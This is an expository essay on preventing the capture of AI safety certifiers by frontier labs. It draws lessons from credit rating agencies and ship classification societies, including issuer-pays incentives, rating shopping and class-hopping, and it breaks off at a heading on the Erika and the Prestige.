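# Preventing the capture of AI certifiers by the labs they certify

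## What an accredited AI certifier does and how one can be captured

Six US companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company will presumably choose and pay its own auditors, since hiring normally involves both. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. The White House accord behind it does not define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires. Desai (2026) criticises this gap in *Schellman CEO*, but Desai's own firm sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter terms.

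Certifiers are outside organisations that judge whether a client's product, or the client itself, meets a standard. Investors have long relied on rating agencies to grade bonds, and insurers on ship classification societies to judge whether vessels are sound. The client often chooses and pays the certifier, an arrangement called the client-pays model. A certifier that depends on its clients' fees may come to judge them leniently. Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are now becoming clients too.

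### The five roles

In the certification of an electric coffee pot, a committee called the standard-setter writes a safety standard. The manufacturer, who is the client, sends samples to a certifier, which tests them and lets the manufacturer print a mark on the box. An accreditor inspects the certifier from time to time to see whether its laboratory is competent and its decisions are sound. A shopper who sees the mark and buys the pot is a relying party, meaning someone who acts on a certificate without being able to check it. For a frontier model, the relying parties include investors, regulators, business customers, and members of the public who never use the model but could be harmed if someone misuses it.

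*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, uses the example of the pot to make a point about the standard-setter. If the standard covers only the pot's cord, a pass is no evidence about the heating element. The certificate would be accurate, but the shopper could still get a shock. A lab could likewise hold an accurate certificate against a standard that omits the theft of its models or the risks of models it uses only in-house.

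One organisation can hold more than one role. In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this work, a government, a trade association or a certifier may own a certification scheme. An accreditor's authority may come from the state, contracts or market acceptance, so "accredited" can mean different things depending on the source of that authority. Accreditation is supposed to convey a certifier's "competence, impartiality and consistent operation" for particular tasks.

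The ISO/IEC vocabulary distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A certifier that no lab owns or directs is independent, but it may still want the lab to pass. The vocabulary also classifies assessments by who performs them. A first party assesses itself, a second party is a user or buyer, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object being assessed. Under a note to the first-party definition, an external body's work still counts as first-party if the body acts on the client's behalf and under its control, so an outside firm's assessment of an AI lab is not necessarily independent.

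### Evaluations, audits and certificates

Suppose a lab promises never to release a model that gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon. An evaluation measures how much help the model gives. An audit compares that measurement with the promise, and may also check whether the lab ran the tests it reported and who approved the release. A certificate is the certifier's statement, based on the audit, that the lab meets the requirement.

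ISO/IEC defines testing, roughly, as determining one or more characteristics of an object. An audit gathers information and evaluates it objectively to find how far the object fulfils stated requirements, and certification is a third party's attestation that it does fulfil them. Carnahan and Phelps stress that a test result contains no attestation, though someone may base one on it. A lab that publishes an outside group's test scores has therefore published evidence, and readers who treat the scores as approval are assuming a judgement that perhaps nobody made.

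Writers on AI use the words more loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation that runs it, and an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process by which a qualified party provides assurance that information is accurate or that standards are being met. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for the technical part and calls the combination of technical and process checks "assurance". Having a fixed requirement and an outsider to apply it matters more than the labels, and both are often missing. Fewer than 5% of the works reviewed in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a survey of audits of integrated AI systems, refer to an established standard or certification, and most of the audits lack an external, independent auditor.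 The law is not much stricter. Of the 136 provisions compared in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty for assessment by an independent third party, with some counted in both groups because the client may choose.

### What counts as capture

The idea of capture comes from the study of government regulators. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. One of his cases was the American railways' fight against trucks in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to a payload of 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Stigler found that weight limits were looser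 in states where farms had more trucks, roads were better, and railways ran longer hauls and so had less to fear from road traffic. Readers have identified the article with "regulatory capture" ever since, although the phrase never appears in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

Stigler inferred a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this makes capture far too easy to find, since nearly every rule benefits somebody. They define regulation as captured when it is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture should offer a model of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, show that regulation shifted away from it, and show that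 the industry deliberately pushed for that shift and had enough effect to explain it.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. Under strong capture, it is worse off than if the state had abolished or wholly replaced the scheme. The same is true of certifiers. A slightly indulgent certifier may still catch most dangerous faults, but one that passes everybody is worse than no certifier if people believe its certificates, because they will skip precautions they would otherwise have taken.

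A certifier is captured when its judgement persistently favours its client's interests over those of the people who rely on the certificate. This definition doesn't require intent. Carpenter and Moss have good reason to require it when deciding whether an industry corrupted its regulator, but someone designing a certification scheme must also guard against unintended bias, because it lets through the same unsafe models. Carpenter and Moss's demand for evidence still applies, so a critic needs an independent view of what the right judgement would have been and a pattern of departures from it in the client's favour.

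A certifier can favor its client at any step. It can agree to a scope that avoids the worst risks, choose easy tests, interpret borderline results generously, or leave a certificate in force after the client has changed the product. None of these requires writing anything false. The danger is a false pass, meaning a certificate for something that does not meet the standard.

False passes can also result from bribery, incompetence or lack of access, and the remedies differ. In bribery, the lab pays for a particular result and both sides know what they are doing; prosecutors can deal with it if they find it. An incompetent certifier should also fail some clients that deserve to pass, and training or stricter accreditation ought to help. Lack of access is harder to tell apart from capture. If the lab decides what the certifier may see, even an honest and able certifier will tend to err in the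 lab's favour, because the lab has every reason to withhold bad news. One way to tell the two apart is to give the certifier more access. An honest certifier's judgements should then get harsher, whereas a captured one will find new reasons to pass the lab.

A single failure of a certified AI system does little to show that the certificate was wrongly granted, unless the standard promised that no failure would ever occur. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014) makes the same argument about bank regulation before 2008. Policies have uncertain results, so a bad outcome does not prove that the decision was bad.

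### When leniency pays

The financial part of the problem fits in one line. Suppose a certifier has finished its work and knows that the client falls short. It can fail the client or give a false pass. Four quantities bear on the choice:

- *F* is the fee that the certifier earns only if the client passes.
- *R* is the future business that it loses by failing the client.
- *q* is the chance that someone exposes a false pass.
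- *V* is what the certifier loses on exposure, through damages, fines, departing clients or the end of its accreditation.

If the certifier fails the client, it forgoes *F* and loses *R*. If it passes the client, it keeps both but faces an expected loss of *q* times *V*. Leniency therefore pays when

*F* + *R* > *qV*.

If *F* is $2 million, *R* is $10 million and *V* is $150 million, a false pass is worth $12 million before accounting for risk. Dividing 12 by 150 gives 0.08, so leniency is profitable whenever *q* is below 8%. At 5%, the expected loss is $7.5 million, which leaves the certifier $4.5 million ahead. At 10%, the expected loss rises to $15 million, and the certifier is $3 million worse off than if it had been honest. These figures are illustrative, and the rule greatly simplifies economists' published models of certifier reputation.

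Most of the temptation in this example comes from *R*, and it would remain even if the client paid the same fee whatever the result. Kwak gives a similar example, though it involves a public regulator. Before the financial crisis, the US Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks and was funded by their fees, seemingly tried to attract "customers" by promising lax regulation. It allowed one bank, IndyMac, to backdate a capital injection, which made the bank look sounder than it was and let it escape further restrictions from the deposit insurer.

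It is also easy to overestimate *q*, the chance of exposure, which may be much lower than the chance that the product is unsafe. A model with a missing safeguard can run for years without a disaster, and during that time nobody may learn that the certificate was wrong. Even after an accident, the certifier is exposed only if someone traces the accident to a fault it should have caught.

Each main safeguard against capture affects one or two of these terms. The table changes one thing at a time from the base example and assumes *R* is five future yearly fees of $2 million each, ignoring interest.

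| Change to the scheme | Term affected | Leniency pays when *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 8% |
| The certifier receives its fee whatever the result | *F* falls to 0 | 6.7% |
| A lottery assigns certifiers to clients, so the client cannot withhold later work | *R* falls to 0 | 1.3% |
| Rotation obliges the certifier to leave after one more year | *R* falls to $2 million | 2.7% |
| Liability doubles the loss on exposure | *V* rises to $300 million | 4% |
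| A second certifier must assess the same client | *q* rises | 8%, but *q* itself is now higher |

Payment reform and random assignment would together reduce the sum of *F* and *R* to zero, so leniency would earn nothing. In practice, a certifier may still hope to sell the lab other services, and the income it expects from them also counts toward *R*. Dual certification, which requires two certifiers to assess the same thing, raises the chance of exposure without changing the threshold. If *q* is 5% with one certifier, and a second has an independent 10% chance of revealing the fault, the combined chance is 14.5% and leniency is no longer profitable. This calculation depends on the certifiers being independent. A second certifier may add almost nothing if both want the same client's goodwill or use the same weak test. Liability also has a limit, since a small firm cannot lose more than it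 owns, whatever a court awards.

### Influences outside the rule

The rule treats the certifier as a single calculating firm that knows the client should fail. In practice, the interests of a certifier's employees can differ from the firm's. An auditor who hopes for a job at the lab, for example, may gain from a false pass that ruins the certifier. This is still ordinary self-interest, but neither *F* nor *R* includes it.

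Sympathy and shared outlook have even less to do with calculation, because the people concerned may sincerely believe that the client deserves to pass. Kwak calls this cultural capture. According to ProMarket's summary, its mechanisms include status and group identification, in which regulators more readily adopt positions from people they see as members of their own group. Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's financial regulator, spoke of "cognitive capture" when supervisors slipped into solving problems with a bank when they should have been enforcing the rules on it. Long before these terms existed, in 1892, the railway lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a client advising against seeking repeal of the law behind the new federal railway commission, predicting that with age it would incline to "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss caution that scholars have quoted this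 letter for decades as proof of capture, when it proves only that Olney expected it.

In *Cultural capture among regulators*, Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie (2025) reviewed 39 works and concluded that in established democracies, the threat of capture usually comes less from bribery than from social and psychological processes that align regulators' beliefs with those of the firms they regulate and marginalize other viewpoints. Their review concerns public officials, but the mechanisms they list, such as closeness and shared networks, seem at least as likely to operate in AI certification, a young field where evaluators and lab staff often trained together and worry about the same risks.

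A lab could influence even an evaluator that takes no money from labs, because the evaluator depends on it for access. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually share non-public information with outsiders under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An evaluator that offends a lab may therefore lose access to the next model, and with it the knowledge that makes its opinion useful. One could count that loss as part of *R*, but pooling the fees or paying them from public funds would not reduce it.

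## Credit rating agencies and the effect of letting clients choose and pay

Credit rating agencies were once paid by the investors who relied on their ratings. A rating is a grade that expresses an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Grades from AAA down to BBB− are called investment grade, lower grades are called "junk", and each step on the scale is a notch. John Moody first sold such grades in 1909, in a manual of American railway bonds, and for about sixty years investors paid for ratings by buying the books. Moody's and Fitch began charging the borrowers, or issuers, around 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed for corporate bonds in 1974.

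Rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers partly because photocopiers let investors read ratings they had not bought. The collapse of the Penn Central railway in 1970 also contributed, because it frightened lenders and gave sound borrowers a reason to pay for proof that they were sound. Regulation also made ratings hard to do without. Many banks, insurers, pension funds and money market funds faced restrictions on buying debt below investment grade, as the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) explains, so an issuer with a poor rating lost a large group of possible buyers. By some accounts, Moody's, S&P and Fitch came to issue about 98% of all ratings.

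### How a mortgage security got its AAA

Suppose that in 2006 an investment bank owns $800 million of subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records, and wants to sell bonds backed by the repayments. It divides the bonds into layers called tranches. Losses on the mortgages fall on the bottom tranche first and work upwards. If the lower tranches make up 20% of the total, the top tranche loses nothing until the pool has lost more than 20%. If the lower tranches are large enough, the bank can make AAA bonds out of loans that nobody would rate AAA individually.

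The bank sends data on the loans, and its proposed tranches, to one or more agencies. At each agency, an analyst runs the data through a model and gives the bank a preliminary opinion on how thick the cushion must be. Suppose one agency requires a 20% cushion and another requires 24%. The bank could sell $640 million of AAA bonds with the lenient agency's rating and $608 million with the strict one's. Investors accept less interest on AAA bonds, so the bank would like to sell the extra $32 million as AAA. It can hire the lenient agency, or mention the lenient figure to the strict one. It can also swap some loans, thicken the cushion slightly, and ask for another run. Finally, a committee at the agency votes, the agency issues the rating, and the bank pays. Examiners from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reported in 2008 that an agency typically earned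 its fee only if it issued the rating, though it sometimes got a smaller sum for work on a deal that went elsewhere.

A bank can legitimately adjust a deal to earn a better rating, since a larger cushion against losses does protect investors. But a bank that can query the rating model repeatedly will also learn which risks it misses. If the model rates two kinds of loan the same, and one is cheaper because it defaults more often, the bank has an incentive to fill the pool with the cheaper kind. An AI lab that could rehearse a certifier's tests before the official run would have the same opportunity to exploit what the tests miss.

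The Senate investigators spent more than a year on the agencies and subpoenaed hundreds of thousands of documents. Some of the emails show that staff knew strict ratings could lose them business. In 2004 an S&P employee wrote of a meeting to discuss adjusting the criteria for some deals "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". Two years later a UBS banker who had heard that S&P's ratings might be much lower than Moody's warned that this would "kill your resi biz", meaning S&P's residential mortgage business. Both messages concern future work, the quantity *R* in the rule for when leniency pays, but neither shows anyone issuing a rating they knew to be false.

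People who objected could suffer for it. In *Statement of Eric Kolchinsky*, Kolchinsky (2010) said that for most of 2007 he ran the Moody's business that rated subprime collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO buys tranches of other deals and divides the income from them into new tranches. Moody's suspended Kolchinsky after he warned its compliance staff of what he believed was a breach of securities law. Other analysts had a reason to please the banks whose deals they rated, because those banks sometimes hired them.

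In July 2007 Moody's and S&P began downgrading hundreds, then thousands, of mortgage securities. More than 90% of the AAA ratings on subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 eventually fell to junk. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations blamed the agencies' drive for market share, pressure from the banks, inaccurate models, understaffing, and rules that led regulated investors to seek high ratings. Congress later considered a board to assign agencies to deals, and the EU required two ratings on securitised debt and some rotation of agencies.

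### Shopping among honest raters

Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but the harm took some thirty years to appear. In 2009, Skreta and Veldkamp offered an explanation that doesn't depend on dishonest raters. In their model, each agency gives an unbiased estimate of an asset's value, and the issuer sees several estimates and publishes only the highest.

Suppose agencies can only pass or fail a product, each wrongly passes a bad one 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Each agency fails a bad product with probability 0.8, so all three fail it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512. A client who tries all three and shows only the best result therefore raises the chance of a false pass from 20% to about 49%. In nearly four-fifths of these false passes, the other two agencies failed the product.

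Suppose that half of all products are bad and that good ones always pass. If every client uses one agency, 10 of every 60 certified products are bad, or 17%. If every client shops among three agencies, the proportion rises to 33%, even though no agency has lowered its standard and an audit of any one of them would find the same error rate as before.

The assumption that the agencies' errors are independent matters a great deal. If all three agencies make the same mistakes, a client gains nothing by shopping and the false-pass rate stays at 20%. Real agencies fall somewhere in between, and Skreta and Veldkamp's explanation for why the trouble arrived late depends on how much their errors differ. Agencies mostly agree on a simple corporate bond but disagree more on a complex security, which makes the best of several ratings more flattering. With three independent and normally distributed errors,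 the highest rating is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the truth. Shopping therefore adds about 0.4 of a notch if the typical error is half a notch, and about 1.7 notches if it is two.

By this reasoning, adding agencies makes the bias worse, because the client has more ratings to choose from. Making investors pay would remove the bias, but Skreta and Veldkamp thought it could also destroy the market for ratings, since each investor would rather read a rating that someone else had bought. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models are probably closer to complex securities than to simple bonds. A lab could commission three honest evaluators and publish only the most favorable report.

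### When reputation fails

*Rating the Raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) modelled the agencies' usual defence, that they depended on their reputation and would not risk it for one fee. In the model, this holds only if an agency earns a large enough share of its income from something other than rating complex products. If complex products are its main business, a self-interested agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough.

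The rule from the previous section helps to explain this, because reputation is part of *V*, the loss on exposure. An agency with a large, separate business in simple bonds could lose that business if it gets a complex rating wrong. An agency that depends on complex deals has little else to protect, and to protect its reputation it would have to turn away the income that the reputation is supposed to bring in. A certifier with frontier labs as its only clients would be in the second position, while a large accounting firm, with other business to protect, would have more to lose.

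Mathis and colleagues largely consider a single agency in isolation. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) adds competing agencies and a mix of buyers, some of whom take ratings at face value. An agency is more inclined to inflate ratings when there are more of these trusting buyers, and during booms, when failures are rare and its reputation is at less risk. Competition can then leave the market worse off than a monopoly would, because issuers can shop between agencies for a better rating. The trusting buyers aren't necessarily naive, since a fund manager whose rules permit any AAA bond may doubt a particular AAA rating and still want the bond's higher yield.

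### When the payer or the competition changed

These are models, and one can build a model to produce almost any result. The best historical test of whether it matters who pays comes from the few years when Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds before and after S&P switched to charging issuers in 1974. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P. After the switch, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

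Using Moody's as the benchmark controls for anything that affected both agencies, such as a recession, but it doesn't show which agency was right. S&P may have been too harsh while investors were paying. That seems less likely given that S&P raised its ratings only on bonds where the conflict of interest was sharper, because the expected fee was larger or the issuer's credit was weaker. An agency correcting its general overcaution would have had no obvious reason to raise only those ratings.

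Fitch was a distant third among rating agencies until mergers and expansion from the late 1990s made it a serious rival to Moody's and S&P, more so in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used that variation to test the effect of competition. Where Fitch's share grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings tracked bond yields less closely and predicted default less accurately. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, disputed this, arguing that Fitch may have grown most in industries that differed in other ways. After controlling for lasting differences between industries, they found no link between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Their result weakens the case that Fitch caused the inflation, but it doesn't show that a third agency improves ratings.

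A different newcomer, Egan-Jones, seems to have improved S&P's ratings. Egan-Jones was a small American agency that sold its ratings to investors. Xia (2014), in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. Afterwards, S&P's ratings responded more to credit risk, and its rating changes carried more information. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, so the comparison is not an experiment, but Xia attributes the improvement mainly to S&P's concern for its reputation.

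Fitch's entry raised *R* because Fitch also sold to issuers, so an issuer who disliked S&P's rating could now threaten to switch. Egan-Jones could not take issuers' fees from S&P, but it could publish a lower rating first and make S&P look slow, which raised *q*, the chance of exposure. A second AI certifier that competes for the labs' fees would have the same effect as Fitch. One that is paid by insurers or business customers, and gains by catching the first certifier's mistakes, would have an effect more like that of Egan-Jones.

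Competition for clients can also raise standards if the better clients want to stand out. *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* covers the ratings of American insurance companies, a market that A.M. Best had long dominated. When S&P entered, it demanded more than A.M. Best for an equivalent grade, and the insurers that sought a second rating were the stronger ones within each A.M. Best grade. They paid for the stricter rating because customers could distinguish it from A.M. Best's. That condition is hard to meet, and it was not met by buyers of mortgage securities whose rules treated all AAA ratings alike.

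### Were the models to blame?

A more charitable account of 2007 is that the agencies made honest mistakes in their modelling. Their models relied on data from years of rising house prices, which gave little indication of what would happen if prices fell everywhere at once, and changing who paid the agencies would not have supplied the missing data. *When AAA Satisfies Nothing (2026)* gives this account some theoretical support. Before the crisis, modellers checked that their models reproduced historical averages and similar summaries, but a finite number of such checks cannot establish how likely extreme losses are, and a AAA rating is a claim about extreme losses. The paper suggests that agencies publish a range instead of a single grade. In its illustration, a bond has a 99.99% chance of surviving if loans default together about as often as they have on average, but only a 65% chance under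 severe stress.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied how one leading agency adjusted its model's results for 916 CDOs. The agency often favoured the issuer by allowing a larger AAA tranche than its main model implied, and the adjustments were larger where the model had allowed less. The usual reasons for departing from a model explained little of these adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Before April 2007, about 91% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's own default standard for AA. Given both the adjustments and this looser standard, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection against losses for a BBB rating.

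The model's ratings were too generous, and the agency's adjustments made them more so. If analysts had made those adjustments in good faith, because they knew things the model left out, the adjusted deals should have done at least as well as the others.

The conflict also affected the rating models. *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (Raiter, 2010) gives weak SEC oversight as the first cause of the failure. Raiter, who headed S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, had told a House committee in 2008 that S&P did not adopt a better model, partly because it already rated nearly every deal and a better model would bring in no more money. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, Moody's and S&P had revised their models by 2006 to make them more accurate, but did not use them to retest the securities they had already rated.

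Bad models probably account for a good part of the losses, and even incorruptible agencies would have issued many AAA ratings they later regretted. But weak science and payment by clients can both be to blame, because a rater risks little by being generous when nobody can show that its rating is wrong. The same problem could arise with AI certifiers, since AI evaluation is a younger science than mortgage modelling was in 2006.

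### Private ratings for insurers

In June 2025 Bloomberg reported that Egan-Jones's top grades for private debt were under scrutiny, and Senator Elizabeth Warren then wrote to Egan-Jones and several other agencies about inflated ratings, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *US Senator writes to ratings agencies after reports of ‘inflating’ private credit* (2025). The ratings at issue are private letter ratings, which normally only the issuer and a few investors see. Unlike public ratings, they come with contract terms that restrict their disclosure, as the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) explains.

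American life insurers are eager users of private ratings. They must hold capital against each bond they own, and the amount depends on the bond's rating, whether public or private. Until 2021 the capital rules sorted bonds into six classes, and AAA and A− bonds had the same basic charge of 0.39% of their value. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their rules, then replaced the six classes with twenty, which made a one-notch difference in rating matter much more to insurers. The basic charge on $100 million of AAA bonds fell from $390,000 to $160,000, while the charge on the same amount of A− bonds rose to $1.02 million.

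Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, found that privately rated bonds grew from roughly 5% of life insurers' bond holdings at the end of 2020 to 10.4% at the end of 2024. Insurers whose existing bonds fared worse under the new rules shifted further into privately rated bonds, especially if they were short of capital. They seem to have sought the private rating itself, since they showed no similar shift towards privately sold bonds with public ratings. On paper, the new rules made the more exposed insurers' portfolios safer, but correcting for inflated private ratings removes about half of the improvement.

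The evidence for inflated ratings comes from comparing bonds issued by the same company in the same quarter. Privately rated bonds carried a capital charge about 1.9 percentage points lower than comparable publicly rated ones. Private bonds are more often backed by collateral, which could justify a better grade, but the comparison controls for such features as far as possible. Privately rated bonds also paid about 0.95 percentage points more interest than public bonds with the same grade, which would be odd if they deserved their grades.

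Part of that extra interest compensates investors because private bonds are hard to sell quickly. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, separated this compensation from the effect of inflated ratings by looking at how often bonds defaulted between 2020 and 2025 and how far their prices moved with trading. They still found inflation, equivalent to about one notch overall and three among investment-grade bonds. Measures based on interest alone would have overstated it substantially.

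Drexler and Polacek describe these ratings as paid for by investors, but investors don't always want strict ratings. In the 1970s, an investor who bought a rating wanted to know whether the bond was safe. An insurer that buys one today also wants a high grade, because that frees capital. Its policyholders and regulator need an accurate rating, but they don't pay for it. In *Assessing the Quality of Bank Loan Ratings*, Gopalan, Gopalan and Koharki (2019) found that ratings were too high for borrowers about whom outsiders knew little. Lenders, like insurers, may welcome inflated ratings because high grades free capital. A business that needs an AI certificate to satisfy its own insurer or regulator might likewise be content with an easy pass, so having the lab's customers pay instead of the lab would not necessarily make the certifier stricter.

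This market isn't a clean test of investor payment, however, because KBRA, a rating agency active in it, discloses that it receives money from issuers and underwriters as well as insurers. Secrecy may also matter as much as who pays. Egan-Jones could embarrass S&P because investors could compare the two agencies' ratings, and a rival has much less chance of doing that when few people are allowed to see a rating.

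*Rating Without Market Discipline* (Li, Oh and Ricciardi, 2026) reported that insurers' privately rated holdings rose from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025. Assets with a private rating were about twice as likely to incur a credit loss as assets with the same public grade, though the rate stayed below 1%, according to The Royal Gazette. Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), who work for KBRA, replied that the study counts accounting write-downs, not defaults, and treats a one-dollar write-down like a multimillion-dollar one. They added that the study cannot show which agency rated which bond, and that its strongest results come from junk bonds, which make up about a tenth of privately rated holdings. Even on the study's own figures, insurers would need only about $4 billion more capital, roughly 0.5% of what they have.

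KBRA has a stake in the answer, but several of these points are fair. The objection about write-downs applies less to Drexler and Polacek, who used defaults. They also found more ratings inflation among investment-grade bonds, which conflicts with the idea that the problem is confined to junk bonds. The $4 billion is small partly because credit losses have been rare so far, and mortgage ratings also looked fine in good years.

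The growth in private ratings has come mostly from smaller agencies. The three largest agencies rated roughly 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while specialised firms went from roughly 2,000 to about 7,000, according to International Monetary Fund figures reported by Institutional Investor. The NAIC compared private ratings with its own assessments and found average gaps of 3.01 notches at smaller agencies and 1.9 at larger ones, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*. In 17 cases the difference moved a bond from junk to investment grade. Fitch used the data in a report critical of its smaller competitors, and KBRA accused it of doing so to win business. The NAIC withdrew the study during the dispute, which makes it weak evidence, although the later estimates fall in much the same range.

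At the federal level, SEC staff also publish a yearly report on the agencies, most recently in April 2026, according to the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*. In the January 2025 edition, they noted insurers' growing use of private ratings, including for setting their capital. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported, in an article listed in *ESMA public response annex (2026)*, that the SEC was raising questions about a rating agency behind the private credit boom.

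The NAIC has voted to give itself the power to challenge ratings it considers unreasonable. Insurance Business' *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* says the power takes effect on 1 January 2026, but KBRA's *Private Credit* says the start has been delayed. The NAIC can use it only when a rating differs from its own view by more than three notches. The average gap at the larger agencies is too small to qualify, though two notches are enough to raise a BB bond from junk to investment grade.

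## Ship classification societies and clients who can switch

A shipowner can change classification societies at any point in a ship's life, whereas bond issuers mostly shop for ratings before a sale. The owner has the strongest reason to switch just after a surveyor finds a defect that is expensive to repair.

Ship classification societies write technical rules for building and maintaining ships, check designs against them, and send surveyors to inspect hulls and machinery. A ship that meets a society's rules is "in class". The oldest society, Lloyd's Register, grew out of a list of ships that London insurers began in 1760 to help them judge the ships they insured. Subscribers paid for the list, much as investors later paid for Moody's manuals, but shipowners now pay for classification. More than fifty organisations offer classification, but the twelve members of the International Association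 of Classification Societies (IACS) set the standards for over 90% of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage.

A ship without class can barely do business, because insurers and ship registries normally require it, and charterers and some ports ask for it too. The certificate lasts five years, with surveys in between, and IACS's *Procedure for Suspension and Reinstatement or Withdrawal of Class* (2019) makes suspension of class automatic when the certificate expires. This gives a society less room to favour a client by treating an expired certificate as valid.

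The societies also work for governments. Every ship sails under the flag of a country, its flag state, which must check that the ship complies with international treaties on safety and pollution. Few flag states have surveyors in ports around the world, so most delegate these checks, called statutory surveys, to classification societies, which then act as "recognised organisations". During a single visit, a surveyor may inspect the hull for the society's own certificate and the lifeboats for the state's.

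The owner chooses and pays the society for both. If the flag state objects to the society, the owner can often register the ship in another country. Registries earn fees from the ships they attract, so the flag state has its own reason not to object.

### How class-hopping works

Suppose a 17-year-old tanker has deck plates that were 20 mm thick when new and must be replaced once they thin to 15 mm. Its classification society measured them at 17 mm two and a half years ago and at 15.5 mm today. They are thinning by 0.6 mm a year and will reach the limit in about ten months. The society imposes a condition of class, meaning a repair that the owner must finish by a set date to keep the certificate. The steel will cost $3 million, and the ship will earn nothing while in the yard.

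The owner asks other societies whether they would take the ship. This can work without anyone lying, because a society that has never seen the earlier measurement knows only that the plates have lost 4.5 mm in 17 years, or about 0.26 mm a year. At that rate they would last nearly two more years, and an honest surveyor might leave them until the next scheduled docking. The owner transfers the ship to the new society, and the repair order stays in the first society's files. This practice is called class-hopping, and it is even easier when the new society is knowingly lenient.

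It also puts pressure on the first society. If the owner has twenty ships and pays $50,000 a year to class each one, a strict surveyor puts $1 million of the society's annual income at risk over one deck. That $1 million is *R* in the rule for when leniency is profitable, and it's small compared with what the owner saves by avoiding the repair. These figures are invented, but fees in this business are typically modest and far smaller than the repair bills.

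Owners also change societies for innocent reasons, such as wanting a newly bought ship classed by the same society as the rest of their fleet. A ban on switching would therefore do some harm, and IACS has instead tried to make sure that a ship's record moves with it.

### Making the record follow the ship

The main rules are in IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021), often called the transfer-of-class agreement. When an owner applies to move a ship, the new society has two working days to notify the old one, which then has two working days to send a list of overdue surveys and conditions of class. The old society must also make its survey records available within a month, including thickness measurements from the last major survey. In the tanker example, the new society would learn of the 17 mm reading. It would also have to enforce the original repair deadline, because unfinished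 conditions of class still apply after a transfer.

The rules for overdue work depend on the ship's age. If the ship is under 15 years old, the new society may check the overdue repairs itself, to the old society's specification. If it is 15 or older, the old society must complete the overdue surveys and clear the overdue conditions before the new one can issue even an interim certificate. The owner of an old ship therefore has to satisfy the same surveyors it wants to leave, which removes most of the gain from switching.

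The new society must also do its own survey, which Lloyd's Register's *Transfer of class* makes more extensive for older ships. A ship under five years old gets the equivalent of an annual survey, while one aged 20 or more needs a full special survey, the most thorough kind, including docking. Societies still compete for this business. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) gives older ships a free preliminary survey, according to its *Transfer of Class FAQs*, although its chief surveyor must specially approve very large ships over 20 years old.

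The procedure has gaps. If the old society doesn't reply within three working days, the new one may rely on the owner's copy of the ship's survey status. Conditions that are not yet overdue can also move to the new society, whatever the ship's age. Liberia, one of the largest flags, has closed the second gap for its own ships. Liberia Maritime Authority's *Change of Class* (2025) requires the old society to clear every condition, overdue or not, on a ship of any age, unless Liberia agrees to a postponement.

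A larger limit is that the procedure binds only societies that submit to IACS's quality checks, so an owner can avoid it by moving to a society outside that group.

### The *Erika* and the *Prestige*

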